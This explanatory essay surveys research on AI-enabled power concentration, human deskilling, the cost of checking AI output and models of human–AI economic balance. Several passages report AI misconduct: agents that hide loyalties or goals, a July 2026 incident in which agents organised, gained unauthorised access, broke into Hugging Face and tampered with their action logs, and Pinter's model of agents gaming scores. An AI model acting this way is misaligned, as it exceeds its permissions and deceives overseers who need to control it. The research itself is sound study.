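AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, serving one person while appearing to serve a company, a ministry or an army. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies the greatest risk here, especially if AI has already replaced the employees who might have noticed. Systems that help design their successors could pass the loyalty on. The plotter would not need to recruit anyone, because people would install and rely on the systems without knowing whom they served. Davidson thinks the plot might succeed with only a small share of a country's military systems if the others did nothing during the crisis. Researchers have built models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but this doesn't show that such a model would pass the tests an army should carry out before using it.

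The third way is exclusive access to the best AI. Plotters normally need lawyers, strategists, engineers and hackers, any of whom could leak the plan. Someone with sole control of millions of expert AI systems could do without these people. The systems might help a president outmanoeuvre the courts and the opposition, or help a company develop weapons without staff who could warn the public. The plotters' targets would have no comparable AI to advise or protect them.

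A decisive lead matters most for exclusive access. It would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, because the people checking a model might have to rely on much weaker AI. But a head of state could build an obedient army without such a lead, using technology that several companies sell. So Forethought thinks the danger would be greater with a single dominant AI project but still serious with several.

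All three ways depend on choices that people could make differently. Armies could keep human soldiers or refuse to buy all their systems from one supplier, and developers could train AI to put the law above any leader. The plotter would also have to trust the AI systems. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were each supposed to complete security tests alone organised themselves on a message board, gained unauthorised internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Chan and colleagues report that the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Anyone who handed an army to systems like these might not control it for long. Forethought accepts this, and expects that some plotters would hold power only until the AI systems took it from them.

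Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America that still holds elections. Parties use AI from big technology companies to choose their candidates, and the AI favours those the companies like. Voters, most of whom have no job, choose whoever offers the best benefits. Events move too fast for the public to follow, and a few rich people decide foreign policy and investment. This path requires a smaller lead than a coup would. Hadshar expects some organisations to gain far larger AI workforces than others even without an intelligence explosion, because rich people can afford more computing power and some organisations will adopt AI sooner. But a slower process gives opponents more time to respond, provided they can still work out what is happening.

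### How likely is it?

The most specific estimates come from *Paths to extreme power concentration*, a Forethought newsletter piece posted on the forum LessWrong by the user nonplus (2026). It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. This assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI does what the people controlling it intend.

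Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. Routes led only by the head of a company add up to about 8%, roughly a third of the total risk.

The figure is lower mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which could notice it becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. A government can send police to a data centre, cut off its electricity, or take over the company. Linch, a reader of Cotra's essay, commented that partial or full nationalisation was much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that nationalisation would let the executive branch decide how companies train their models.

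A head of government already commands the army and has a legal claim to obedience. In a democracy, such a leader may lack technical skill and loyal AI, which a company could supply in return for protection from regulators and rivals. An autocrat is less constrained by courts and voters but would need to beat other countries in the AI race. Chan and colleagues warn that if a country seemed about to win, its rivals could threaten or take military action before its lead became decisive. If one country did pull far enough ahead, a coup there could decide who ruled the rest of the world.

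nonplus describes these percentages as a mixture of gut estimates and a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and gives wide ranges for them. Such a model can keep someone's guesses consistent, but it adds no evidence and can magnify small differences of opinion. If a takeover requires four steps, someone who gives each step a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 24% overall, while someone who gives each step 50% gets 6%. No past case could prove either of them wrong.

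The two assumptions matter just as much. If someone thought superintelligence had a 60% chance of arriving this century, and that developers would then have a 50% chance of solving alignment, the 23% would become about a 7% chance of this outcome. If both assumptions held, a small group could also rule more easily, because it would have capable, obedient AI to replace other people.

The 8% for company leaders depends on the government noticing in time. Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, so outsiders might not see a sudden acceleration until the next release. Cotra worries about this case, and suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use themselves and to train their models to obey the law. A government would have many chances to step in if a decisive lead took two years to build, but if it took two months, officials might not have time for even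 one inspection.

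## What happens to human skill and judgement when machines do the inventing?

People's abilities depend on schooling, practice and the company they keep, all of which could weaken as machines take over difficult work. Forecasters usually leave this out, because they compare AI with a fixed standard of human ability. If people's abilities did decline, AI's lead over them would grow even in years when AI didn't improve. People would also lose leverage, because they can't threaten to stop doing a job they can no longer do, or hold a developer to account for work they can't judge.

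### Carvalho's productivity collapse

Carvalho describes four feedback loops that could make people much less productive. In each one, AI replaces some human thinking, people get worse at it, and firms then have more reason to automate.

Students choose what to learn partly by what they expect to earn from it. Google DeepMind's program AlphaCode performed about as well as the median entrant in coding competitions, and its 2023 successor beat 85% of entrants. A teenager who reads about this may decide that learning to code isn't worth the effort. If enough teenagers decide the same, Carvalho suggests, the program might outperform 95% of the next generation without having changed. More firms would then use it, and its developer could use that experience to improve it.

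Skills also support each other. People who have learned a second language find a third easier. Someone who leaves one task to AI may therefore get worse at another and end up handing that over too. Carvalho says that in his own field, economics, people who have never practised constructing proofs struggle to picture the structures that could explain puzzling data. Senior researchers often do little except propose ideas and manage teams, but he thinks that to do this well they need their early training, such as a biologist's time in the laboratory or a historian's in the archive.

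People learn partly from classmates, colleagues and neighbours. If AI discourages some young people from learning a skill, their friends have fewer people to learn it from. Carvalho expects weak skills among the least able to also hold back people who would have become experts.

Habits such as punctuality and persistence spread from person to person too. Carvalho imagines a neighbourhood where AI puts many adults out of work. They lose the routine of working, and the children around them see fewer adults with that routine. Even a temporary wave of unemployment could lower productivity there for a long time, which would encourage firms to automate more jobs.

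Carvalho presents all this as part of a tail risk, and he accepts that AI currently makes people more productive in customer support, medical diagnosis and software development. He points out that literacy fell sharply in Europe after the Western Roman Empire collapsed, and that colonised peoples lost ways of working and living they had kept for thousands of years. These cases show that societies can lose skills quickly, but they are poor guides to the effects of a useful tool, since colonisers took away land and children and suppressed local customs.

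A feedback loop can also fade out. If a 10-point fall in skill caused a further fall of 5 points, then 2.5 and so on, the total fall would level off near 20 points. If firms still needed some human programmers, a shortage of them would raise their pay and attract students back. But this correction would be slow in professions that take ten years to learn, and it wouldn't happen at all if firms needed no human workers.

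### When checking costs more than doing

One thing firms may go on needing people for is checking what machines produce. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that this will limit the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks.)

In their model, the cost of having AI do a task keeps falling as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person check the result is w × t / S, where w is the wage, t is how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, and S is accumulated human experience. At $100 an hour, a result that takes ten hours to judge costs $1,000 to check if S is 1. If S falls by half, the same check costs $2,000. Comparing the two costs gives four kinds of work:

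| | Affordable to check | Too expensive or impossible to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Hard to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The first popular AI products made things that people could judge in seconds, such as chat replies, pictures and short code snippets. A huge AI-written program falls in the runaway risk zone because a firm can generate it cheaply but can't afford to have someone audit every line.

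Firms can have a financial reason to use unchecked work even when checking it would be better overall. Suppose a check costs $500, and 1 in 100 unchecked jobs has a serious fault that costs the firm $20,000 and other people $100,000. Without the check, faults cost the firm an average of $200 per job, so it saves $300 by skipping it. But when other people's losses are included, faults cost an average of $1,200 per job, which is more than the price of the check.

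Catalini and colleagues call the resulting flow of bad work a "Trojan Horse" externality (an externality is a cost that falls on outsiders). Its size is (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of work AI agents do, s is the share that people can check, and τ measures how closely unchecked work follows human intentions. If agents do 1,000 jobs, people check 600, and 90% of the rest turn out as intended, 40 bad jobs go undetected. If the agents then do 10,000 jobs and people can still check only 600, the number rises to 940, so a tenfold increase in output produces more than twenty times as many hidden failures.

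If this goes far enough, it leads to what Catalini and colleagues call a Hollow Economy, in which measured output is enormous but people get little benefit from it and lose control over what the economy does. An AI hedge fund might earn steady returns for years by taking hidden risks that eventually ruin it. A teaching program might score well for helpfulness by giving students the answers, but leave them unable to do the work themselves.

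Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI system used to check another will tend to miss the other's errors if both learned from similar data. Epoch AI's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work gives this some support. Proofs written in Lean are an exception, because the program that checks them follows fixed rules instead of learning from data.

### Where will the checkers come from?

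Catalini and colleagues expect experience to shrink just as it becomes most valuable, because people build it by doing routine work when they are junior. They call this the Missing Junior Loop, and model it as

dS/dt = δ × E^γ × (W + σP)^(1−γ) − dS

where S is again the stock of experience, E is time spent in education, W is time spent on routine work and P is time spent practising in simulations. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how realistic those simulations are. γ is the weight of theory relative to practice, δ sets how fast people learn, and the d in the last term is the rate at which experience wears away as people forget or retire.

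Education and practice multiply each other, so neither can fully replace the other. If they matter equally (γ = ½) and there are no simulations, cutting routine work by three-quarters halves the flow of new experience. Eliminating routine work stops that flow, however long people study. How fast experience would decline depends on numbers that would have to be measured in each profession.

In an early example from surgery, a 2019 study by Matt Beane, cited by Catalini and colleagues, found that robots left trainees with so little to do that they had to pick up essential skills in unofficial ways. Catalini and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-workers, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 16%, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated where AI mostly replaced people's work, while employment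 held steady or grew where it mostly assisted them. This fits the theory, although the 2025 study measured employment and not what people learned on the job.

Established experts have a different problem, which Catalini and colleagues call the Codifier's Curse. Whenever a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, the correction becomes training data that helps the next system work without the lawyer. Lawyers as a group might be better off withholding their corrections, but any one lawyer who did so would lose the fee to a competitor.

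If output is worth little until someone vouches for it, experienced checkers could have a lot of bargaining power, much as air traffic controllers do. But the Codifier's Curse suggests that they would lose this power by doing the checking. In the economist Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model, which Catalini and colleagues dispute, AI eventually does every task that growth requires, so growth no longer depends on human checkers. Labour's share of income in the model falls towards zero, although wages don't collapse.

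Catalini and colleagues identify three forces that could prevent a Hollow Economy. Better monitoring tools could summarise what AI agents have done so that experts can check it quickly. Developers could build systems that fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can supervise them. And AI could train people faster than apprenticeships did, by giving each learner realistic practice on rare and difficult cases, as pilots already get for engine failures.

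The training proposal depends heavily on who pays. An apprentice earns a wage while learning because the work is useful to the employer. Simulated practice produces nothing to sell, so a firm that trains a junior this way bears the cost and may then lose the junior to a rival.

### What people can do once the AI is gone

Experiments have begun to test whether AI helps people learn or takes the place of learning. The useful ones measure people's performance with the AI and then without it, because AI can improve one result and worsen the other.

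*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes a trial in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned about a thousand high-school mathematics students to practise with or without AI. Students who had an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, then 17% worse on an exam they took alone. Another group, whose GPT-4 tutor was instructed to give hints instead of solutions, did 127% better on practice problems than students without AI, and their exam results were not detectably worse. Practice scores alone would have made both tutors look effective.

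Adults can also do worse after losing AI help, even on simple material. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 585 people worked on fraction problems, 308 of them with AI at first. The AI group did better until it lost access to the assistant. It then solved 71% of the last three problems, which everyone did unaided, a smaller share than the people who had worked alone throughout. The AI group also seemed more inclined to skip problems, but that difference could be due to chance.

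*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, who did the research at Anthropic, found a larger gap among programmers. They had 52 mostly junior software engineers learn an unfamiliar code library, and gave a randomly chosen half an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assistant saved hardly any time. Engineers who asked it to explain things tended to score much better than those who let it write the code. The sample is small, but Anthropic sells coding assistants and had no commercial reason to want this result.

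These people were learning something new, whereas Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors who were already experts. Four Polish clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel during an examination. When doctors worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The study covered 1,443 such examinations by 19 doctors. It did not assign patients at random, so the later group may have differed in some way, and three months is a surprisingly short time for experienced doctors to lose that much skill. A randomised trial would be worth its cost, because a missed adenoma can kill someone.

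The evidence on scientific research is thinner. Some scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that AI saved them time, but they were describing work done with AI, so their answers can't show how well they would now manage without it.

Other experiments found that some gains remained when people worked without AI again. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), less educated people who had used an AI assistant did modestly better on a follow-up exercise without it than similar people who had not used one. They still scored 0.2 standard deviations below more educated participants. For the more educated, the gain on the follow-up was about 0.07 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither group did worse for having used AI. The follow-up took place shortly after people had used the assistant, so the benefit may not last.

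AI can also act as a coach. The evidence review describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of that size would lift an average person above about 84% of the group's starting scores.

Together, the studies suggest that people learn more when they do the thinking and AI responds to it than when AI does the thinking. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, examined this more directly with logic puzzles. They varied the cost of asking AI for help, and people asked more often when the cost was low. Those who asked did worse once help was unavailable, while those who put in more effort themselves improved more. This may be because people who find puzzles hard ask for more help. Wu and colleagues used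 a statistical model to allow for starting ability, but it can't rule out that explanation as firmly as random assignment could. The evidence review makes a similar point about the classroom trials, which randomly assigned software to students but not ways of thinking.

None of this tests the most damaging effects Carvalho describes. An experiment that lasts an hour or a school term can detect lost practice, but not whether teenagers will stop choosing difficult subjects or a neighbourhood will run out of role models. Those effects would take years and would show up first in university applications and hiring.

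Unaided skill matters even if the AI is always there, because people who can't work without it depend on its supplier. A hospital whose doctors could no longer manage without their AI would face a severe hold-up problem, since the supplier could raise the price or withdraw the system. The hospital would also be less likely to notice if the system got worse. Few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division, but a calculator's maker can't raise its price after the sale or take it back.

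### Should people hand over decisions?

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly debated whether people should let more capable systems decide for them. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems.

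People who favor deferring to AI often start with self-driving cars. They argue that once statistics show these cars crash less often than human drivers, people who insist on driving put lives at risk. By the same reasoning, if AI someday made better decisions than people about curing diseases or preventing disasters, refusing to defer to it would seem irrational, or even unethical.

Mills found similar ideas in past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research groups and give orders to the humans in them, and he sketched one possible economy in which AI would distribute resources according to what it thought worth rewarding in people. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even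 where they made worse decisions.

Executives at other companies took the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said people should have agency over the future.

OpenAI's Dean Ball gave the most developed argument in a Harvard lecture, which he adapted as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He presented it as his own opinion, not the company's. By "silent consensus" he means the common industry belief that machines will inevitably replace people in running society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people hold this belief because they think the outcome is unavoidable, not because they think it is good. He replies that if people who held it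 five or ten years ago had been told what today's AI can do, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He admits he could be wrong, particularly if companies run by AI start to beat companies run by people.

Amodei answered Axios the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but has mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would accept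 limits on how independently AI builds the next AI, and would slow or stop some uses to give workers time to adapt. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with Amodei's criticism of the slogans.

Axios stood by its report. Amodei cited earlier essays and interviews in which he had called for democratic oversight (Castro, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, 2026), but he didn't address the remarks Axios had quoted (The Straits Times, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026). Connor Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit.

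The executives' stated positions on the central question are hard to tell apart. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei called handing over government a "terrible idea" too. Both also sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and have commercial reasons to reassure a worried public.

The essayist Scott Alexander defends a handover more openly. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes him as saying that if people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose its own direction and humanity's. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such a system was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent. The first question is the most extreme form of the checking problem, because people would have to judge a system far more capable than themselves and might not get a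 second chance if they were wrong.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is clear for driving a car but less clear inside a government, where officials do much of the governing through tasks such as assessing benefit claims, drafting rules and forecasting what a tax will raise. If AI did all of these, elected politicians would still formally be in charge. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within 5 to 20 years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science. A minister who didn't understand these fields could end up never using the legal right to overrule an AI adviser, having no independent way to tell when the adviser was wrong.

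## Under what conditions could machine and human innovation stay in balance?

A balance between people and machines would have to survive shocks such as a recession, a bad government or a sudden improvement in AI. Economists call a situation an equilibrium if nobody has a reason to change what they are doing. An equilibrium is stable if things return to it after a small disturbance, as a marble does at the bottom of a bowl. A marble resting on top of an upturned bowl is also in equilibrium, but after a slight knock it rolls off and does not return. A stable equilibrium is not necessarily desirable, since a society in which nobody could invent anything without a machine might be very stable.

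### A tipping point in numbers

Let h be the share of people who keep the skills needed to innovate, such as designing an experiment or recognising a promising idea. Suppose each young person observes three adults at random and keeps these skills only if at least two of the three have them. The chance of that is 3h²(1 − h) + h³, so next period's share is 3h² − 2h³.

The share stays where it is at three values: 0, 0.5 and 1. From anywhere else it moves:

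| Period | Starting above one half | Starting below one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.028 |

The values 0 and 1 are stable. The value 0.5 is a tipping point, because a small gap from it grows by about 50% each period. Two societies that start at 0.49 and 0.51 therefore end up near 0 and 1 respectively.

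This curve is only an illustration. Nobody has measured how innovating skills spread, and the threshold of one half comes from the rule about three adults. A real society might have a different threshold or none. But if skills spread this way, the size of a shock matters less than whether it pushes the society past the threshold. Carvalho draws a similar distinction when he describes his worst case as a "phase transition" rather than a local shock to the existing equilibrium.

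A government can try to change the starting share. From 0.45, the share would fall to 0.425 in the next period. If a single training programme first raised it to 0.55, it would instead rise to 0.575 and keep rising without further spending. A programme of the same size that raised the share from 0.35 to 0.45 would only delay the decline.

The other option is to raise the curve. Suppose the government permanently funds apprenticeships so that 10% of people keep the skills whatever the adults around them do. Next period's share becomes 0.1 + 0.9(3h² − 2h³). The tipping point drops from one half to one third, and the low resting point rises from 0 to one sixth. If the guarantee covered more than one person in nine, the tipping point and the low resting point would both disappear, and the share would climb from any starting point.

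AI could move the curve the other way. Suppose 15% of the people who would otherwise have kept their skills drop them in each period because a machine does the work just as well. The high resting point then disappears, and even a society where everyone has the skills eventually loses them. After five periods the share of people with the skills would still be 0.69 and falling by only about 0.03 per period, so the loss would seem to be levelling off, but eight periods later the share would be 0.14.

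### Would stronger machines trade with people?

Economists have started to build formal models of economies with both people and capable AI. The bleakest result comes from *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which examines when one agent, human or machine, would buy from another.

In the model, a fixed amount of money circulates among agents, and each agent spends fixed shares of its money on its own products and on other agents' products. Each agent tries to maximize its benefit per period in the very long run. With two agents, A and B, A's long-run benefit per period is q[pb + (1 − p)a] / (p + q), where p is the share of A's money that goes to B, q is the share of B's money that goes to A, and a and b are the benefits A gets from a dollar spent on its own products and on B's.

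Suppose A gets 10 units of benefit from each dollar it spends at home and 15 from each dollar it spends on B's work. If both spend everything on each other, each holds half the money in the long run, so A gets half of 15, or 7.5. If A stops buying from B while B keeps buying from A, A ends up with all the money and gets 10. A therefore stops buying, even though B's work is 50% better. If B's work were worth 25 per dollar, A would get 12.5 by trading and would keep buying. Trade can last only if each side at least doubles its benefit per dollar by buying from the other.

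The model also has a tipping point. If buying from the other would triple each agent's benefit, A does best by spending all its money on B when B spends more than half of its own on A. When B spends less than half, A does best by spending nothing on B. Full trade and no trade are therefore both stable equilibria, while partial trade is unstable.

Cai and colleagues then consider two powerful AI agents and two people, and assume that every buyer gets more per dollar from either AI than from either person. In every equilibrium, the AIs and the people don't trade with each other. An AI that bought from people could always do better by spending the same money on itself. Since the AIs would buy nothing from people, a person who bought from the AIs would eventually run out of money. The people still trade with each other, but superintelligence brings them no benefit.

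The weakest assumption is that the benefit from a dollar never changes, so prices cannot adjust. If a plumber cut her rates by 90%, a dollar would buy ten times as much plumbing, and an AI might then find her worth hiring. In the model, the dollar would still buy the same amount. Cai and colleagues also plan to relax the assumptions that the money supply is fixed and that agents care only about the very long run.

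The reasoning about money still matters because people can keep buying from machines only if money comes back to them. That money could come from wages, dividends or taxes on AI companies, but the model leaves out dividends and taxes. It also leaves out the danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, that machines would outbid people for land and energy.

### When markets discipline AI, and when they fail

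Economists usually expect competition to punish waste. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether competition would also restrain AI agents that pursue their own goals.

In Pinter's model, each company gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some for useful work, such as writing software, and may divert the rest to raising its own score, perhaps by passing tests without solving the underlying problem. Its objective includes both the company's profit and the score.

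Diversion then has two opposing effects on the agents' incentive to do useful work. When agents everywhere divert more capacity, companies have less useful AI for their engineers to work with, so they want fewer engineers and wages fall. Cheaper labour and scarcer AI make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents more reason to do it. But diversion also makes a disaster that hits every company more likely. Pinter gives the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as an example of agents harming outsiders. A disaster would destroy profits but leave the agents' scores intact, so useful work becomes less attractive to them as the risk rises.

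With one set of illustrative numbers, the model has three equilibria, in which agents divert about 3%, 35% or 87% of capacity. The probability of a disaster, which destroys 99% of output, is then roughly 14%, 83% or 99% respectively. The 35% equilibrium is a tipping point, like the 0.5 in the skills example. If everyone expects slightly less diversion than that, diversion falls towards 3%, and if they expect slightly more, it grows towards 87%.

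The curve shifts with the weight that agents put on their scores, which is 0.023 in the example. If the weight rose above about 0.027, only the bad equilibrium would remain, and an economy that had seemed healthy could deteriorate abruptly. Lowering the weight to 0.023 again might not undo the damage, because the bad equilibrium persists until the weight falls to about 0.017. Agents with slightly worse goals could therefore do much more harm, and to undo it, developers would have to make those goals better than they were originally.

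Companies in this model install too much AI capacity because each one ignores how its agents add to the risk for the others. If every company simply spent more on checking its agents, people might be no better off. Useful work would increase and wages would rise with it, which would make useful AI work less profitable and partly restore the incentive to divert. A small shift of money from new capacity to checking helps if all companies make it together. In a version with two industries, though, companies can invest too little in one of them, so a general tax on AI capacity could do harm.

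Pinter asked leading AI models for realistic values, and their central answers imply a single equilibrium with little diversion, "for now". This is weak evidence because it relies on AI systems to estimate how badly AI systems behave. Pinter acknowledges that the dangerous feedback also depends on another fragile assumption, and disappears if disasters cut the agents' scores as much as they cut profits. For the long run, I would most doubt the assumption that companies always need human labour.

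 Without that need, the part of the discipline that works through wages would vanish.

### Teams with different gaps

People might stay useful because they differ from each other more than copies of a machine do. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, builds a model around this idea. Its example firm has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer the reverse. The product needs both skills, so the firm's competence is measured by the harmonic mean of its average coding and writing skills, which is low if either is low.

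If competence is the harmonic mean of coding and writing scores, a coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 2 / (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. A firm with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each task, so its competence is 5. An AI that scores 4 at both tasks has a competence of 4, more than twice that of either person working alone. But a thousand copies of it still average 4 at each task, because they all have the same gaps. A human team of the same size that works together equally well is therefore more competent. Tests that compare one AI with one person would miss this advantage.

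Firm size depends on a separate ability, coordination. Human firms stop growing because meetings multiply and information gets lost between teams. Copies of one AI might avoid this, since they can pass on their complete working state. In the model, if AI coordination crossed a threshold, output per copy would keep rising as the firm grew, and a single AI firm would take over any sufficiently large market. People would keep some jobs in markets too small for such a firm to benefit from its size.

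AI agents still have room to improve at coordinating with one another. Imas and colleagues cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who in September 2026 attributed less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs to coordination among agents and the rest to single agents working for a long time.

People can lose income in the model long before they lose their jobs. When an AI about as capable as the average person arrives, all fourteen people stay employed, but specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 because copies of the AI add to supply and push down prices. Job losses can also come suddenly. In one run, the AI's skill at each task, including coding and writing, stays at 4 while its coordination improves. All twelve specialists lose their jobs at once when AI firms become cheaper than human ones.

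The model's weakest assumption is that there is only one type of AI. Humans have an advantage in the model because they are varied, but AI systems could be varied too. A developer could train one system to specialise in code and another in prose, or a firm could combine systems from rival companies.

All three models leave out politics. Nobody in them can vote, tax, strike or seize anything, so the models can show whether people would keep earning money but not whether anyone would respect those people's rights.

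### Between weak and overbearing states

In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty depends on a balance between the state and the rest of society. They call the state Leviathan, following Thomas Hobbes. A "despotic Leviathan" dominates its citizens, while an "absent Leviathan" is too weak to protect them from each other. Free societies are in the corridor between the two, where the state is capable but citizens are organised enough to control it. Both the state and society have to keep growing stronger, because if either falls behind, the country could leave the corridor.

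Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI could push a society out of the corridor in either direction. A government with advanced AI could watch and control people more closely than any government before it. If advanced AI instead spread widely, private groups could become more capable than the state and disregard its authority. This complicates the usual remedy for concentrated power, because spreading AI protects people from a despot but may also strengthen those who want to defy a legitimate government.

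Bullock and colleagues expect much of the change to happen inside public offices. Officials now use discretion in deciding who gets a permit or a benefit. Automation would move that discretion into the design of a system, and whoever designs it could change thousands of decisions at once. Bullock and colleagues recommend keeping meaningful human oversight, using technology that protects privacy, and finding new ways for citizens to take part in decisions.

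A balance is harder to keep because governments can adopt AI too slowly or too quickly. Bullock, in *Future-Proofing Governance in the Age of AGI*, compares liberal democracy to walking a high wire. A government that adopts AI too slowly lets criminals outpace it, and one that adopts it too quickly, without safeguards, may become a surveillance state. Hammond explores slow adoption in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan Part III*, where governments that lag break up or shrink to a few core functions.

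Buying AI doesn't automatically make a state stronger. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used a model to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up. An AI developer would probably fix such a problem faster, so private power could outgrow the state even if both had the same models.

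The corridor is useful mainly as a warning that a remedy can go too far. It is a poor measure because nobody can say how wide it is or how close a given country is to the edge, and almost any policy can be defended as a step towards the middle.

### Counting AI as a fourth power

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) think that two sides are too few. They describe today's society as a balance between people, the state and enterprises, and add some AI systems as a fourth actor. In their sense, an actor is something that others have to plan around, whose outputs they treat as decisions and that they can't easily bypass, and it need not be conscious. A bank's fraud-detection system qualifies if its alerts freeze accounts and staff go along with them.

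Each of the four can hold five kinds of power: economic power, control of information, influence over how people interpret that information, recognised authority, and physical force. For example, AI's strength today is mainly in handling and interpreting information, while the state has courts and armies. The proposed remedy, borrowed from constitutions, is to divide power among several centres so that each can check the others.

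AI's authority is fragile because it comes from the people and institutions that rely on it. An algorithm can't apologise and promise reform after a scandal, as a minister can. When exams were cancelled in 2020, the British government used an algorithm to assign grades, and it marked down students from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, the government dropped the algorithm and used teachers' assessments instead. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues see this as a sign of instability, but it also shows that people were able to check the algorithm, because teachers still knew how to grade.

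Calling AI a separate actor can hide who benefits from it. If a model reliably does what its developer wants, it won't limit the developer's power, and society still has three actors, one of which has become much stronger. The idea of a fourth actor is therefore more useful as a description of a power shift than as a way to maintain balance. The proposal also relies on courts, elections and markets that already work, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues limit it to liberal democracies.

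### Steering AI towards complementing people

Developers and governments could influence what kind of AI is built, as well as who controls it. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues for technology that makes human skill more valuable. It distinguishes five kinds of technological change: making workers more productive, making capital more productive, automating tasks, letting less skilled people do expert work, and creating new tasks that need human expertise. Only creating new tasks unambiguously helps workers. For example, a tool that lets anyone do expert work may help beginners but lower experts' pay.

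They compare two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics, an occupation with 161,000 workers and median pay of $79,000 in the United States. One uses cameras and sensors to guide an untrained person, "any kid with a screwdriver", through each repair until robots take over the work. The other helps a trained mechanic by suggesting tests, handling the paperwork and generating practice cases. Only the second tool gives people a reason to become mechanics, though both get aeroplanes repaired.

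Acemoglu and colleagues think AI that assists people is often also a better product than AI that automates their work. An automated system has to work almost perfectly because nobody is there to catch its mistakes. An assistant can be useful even if it makes many mistakes, and it doesn't have to do the whole job, just as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis.

They think markets still produce too little of it because leading firms expect higher returns from replacing expertise, earlier choices shape later ones, and many AI researchers' highest goal is to build machines that surpass people at everything. The nine policies they consider include public investment in health care and education, tax reform, stronger competition and a greater say for workers. They would also discourage "expertise theft". A lawyer whose corrections train an AI replacement, for example, might then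 have some claim to the proceeds.

This case is strongest while AI is unreliable, and AI is quickly becoming more reliable. Carvalho recalls that in 2023 Acemoglu and Johnson found it reassuring that AI did not seem to be advancing enough to cause mass joblessness. In the past, new tasks helped workers because machines could not do them. If AI can learn a new task as fast as a person can, the task doesn't create a job. Carvalho fears that people who lose cognitive work may find no higher-level work to move into.

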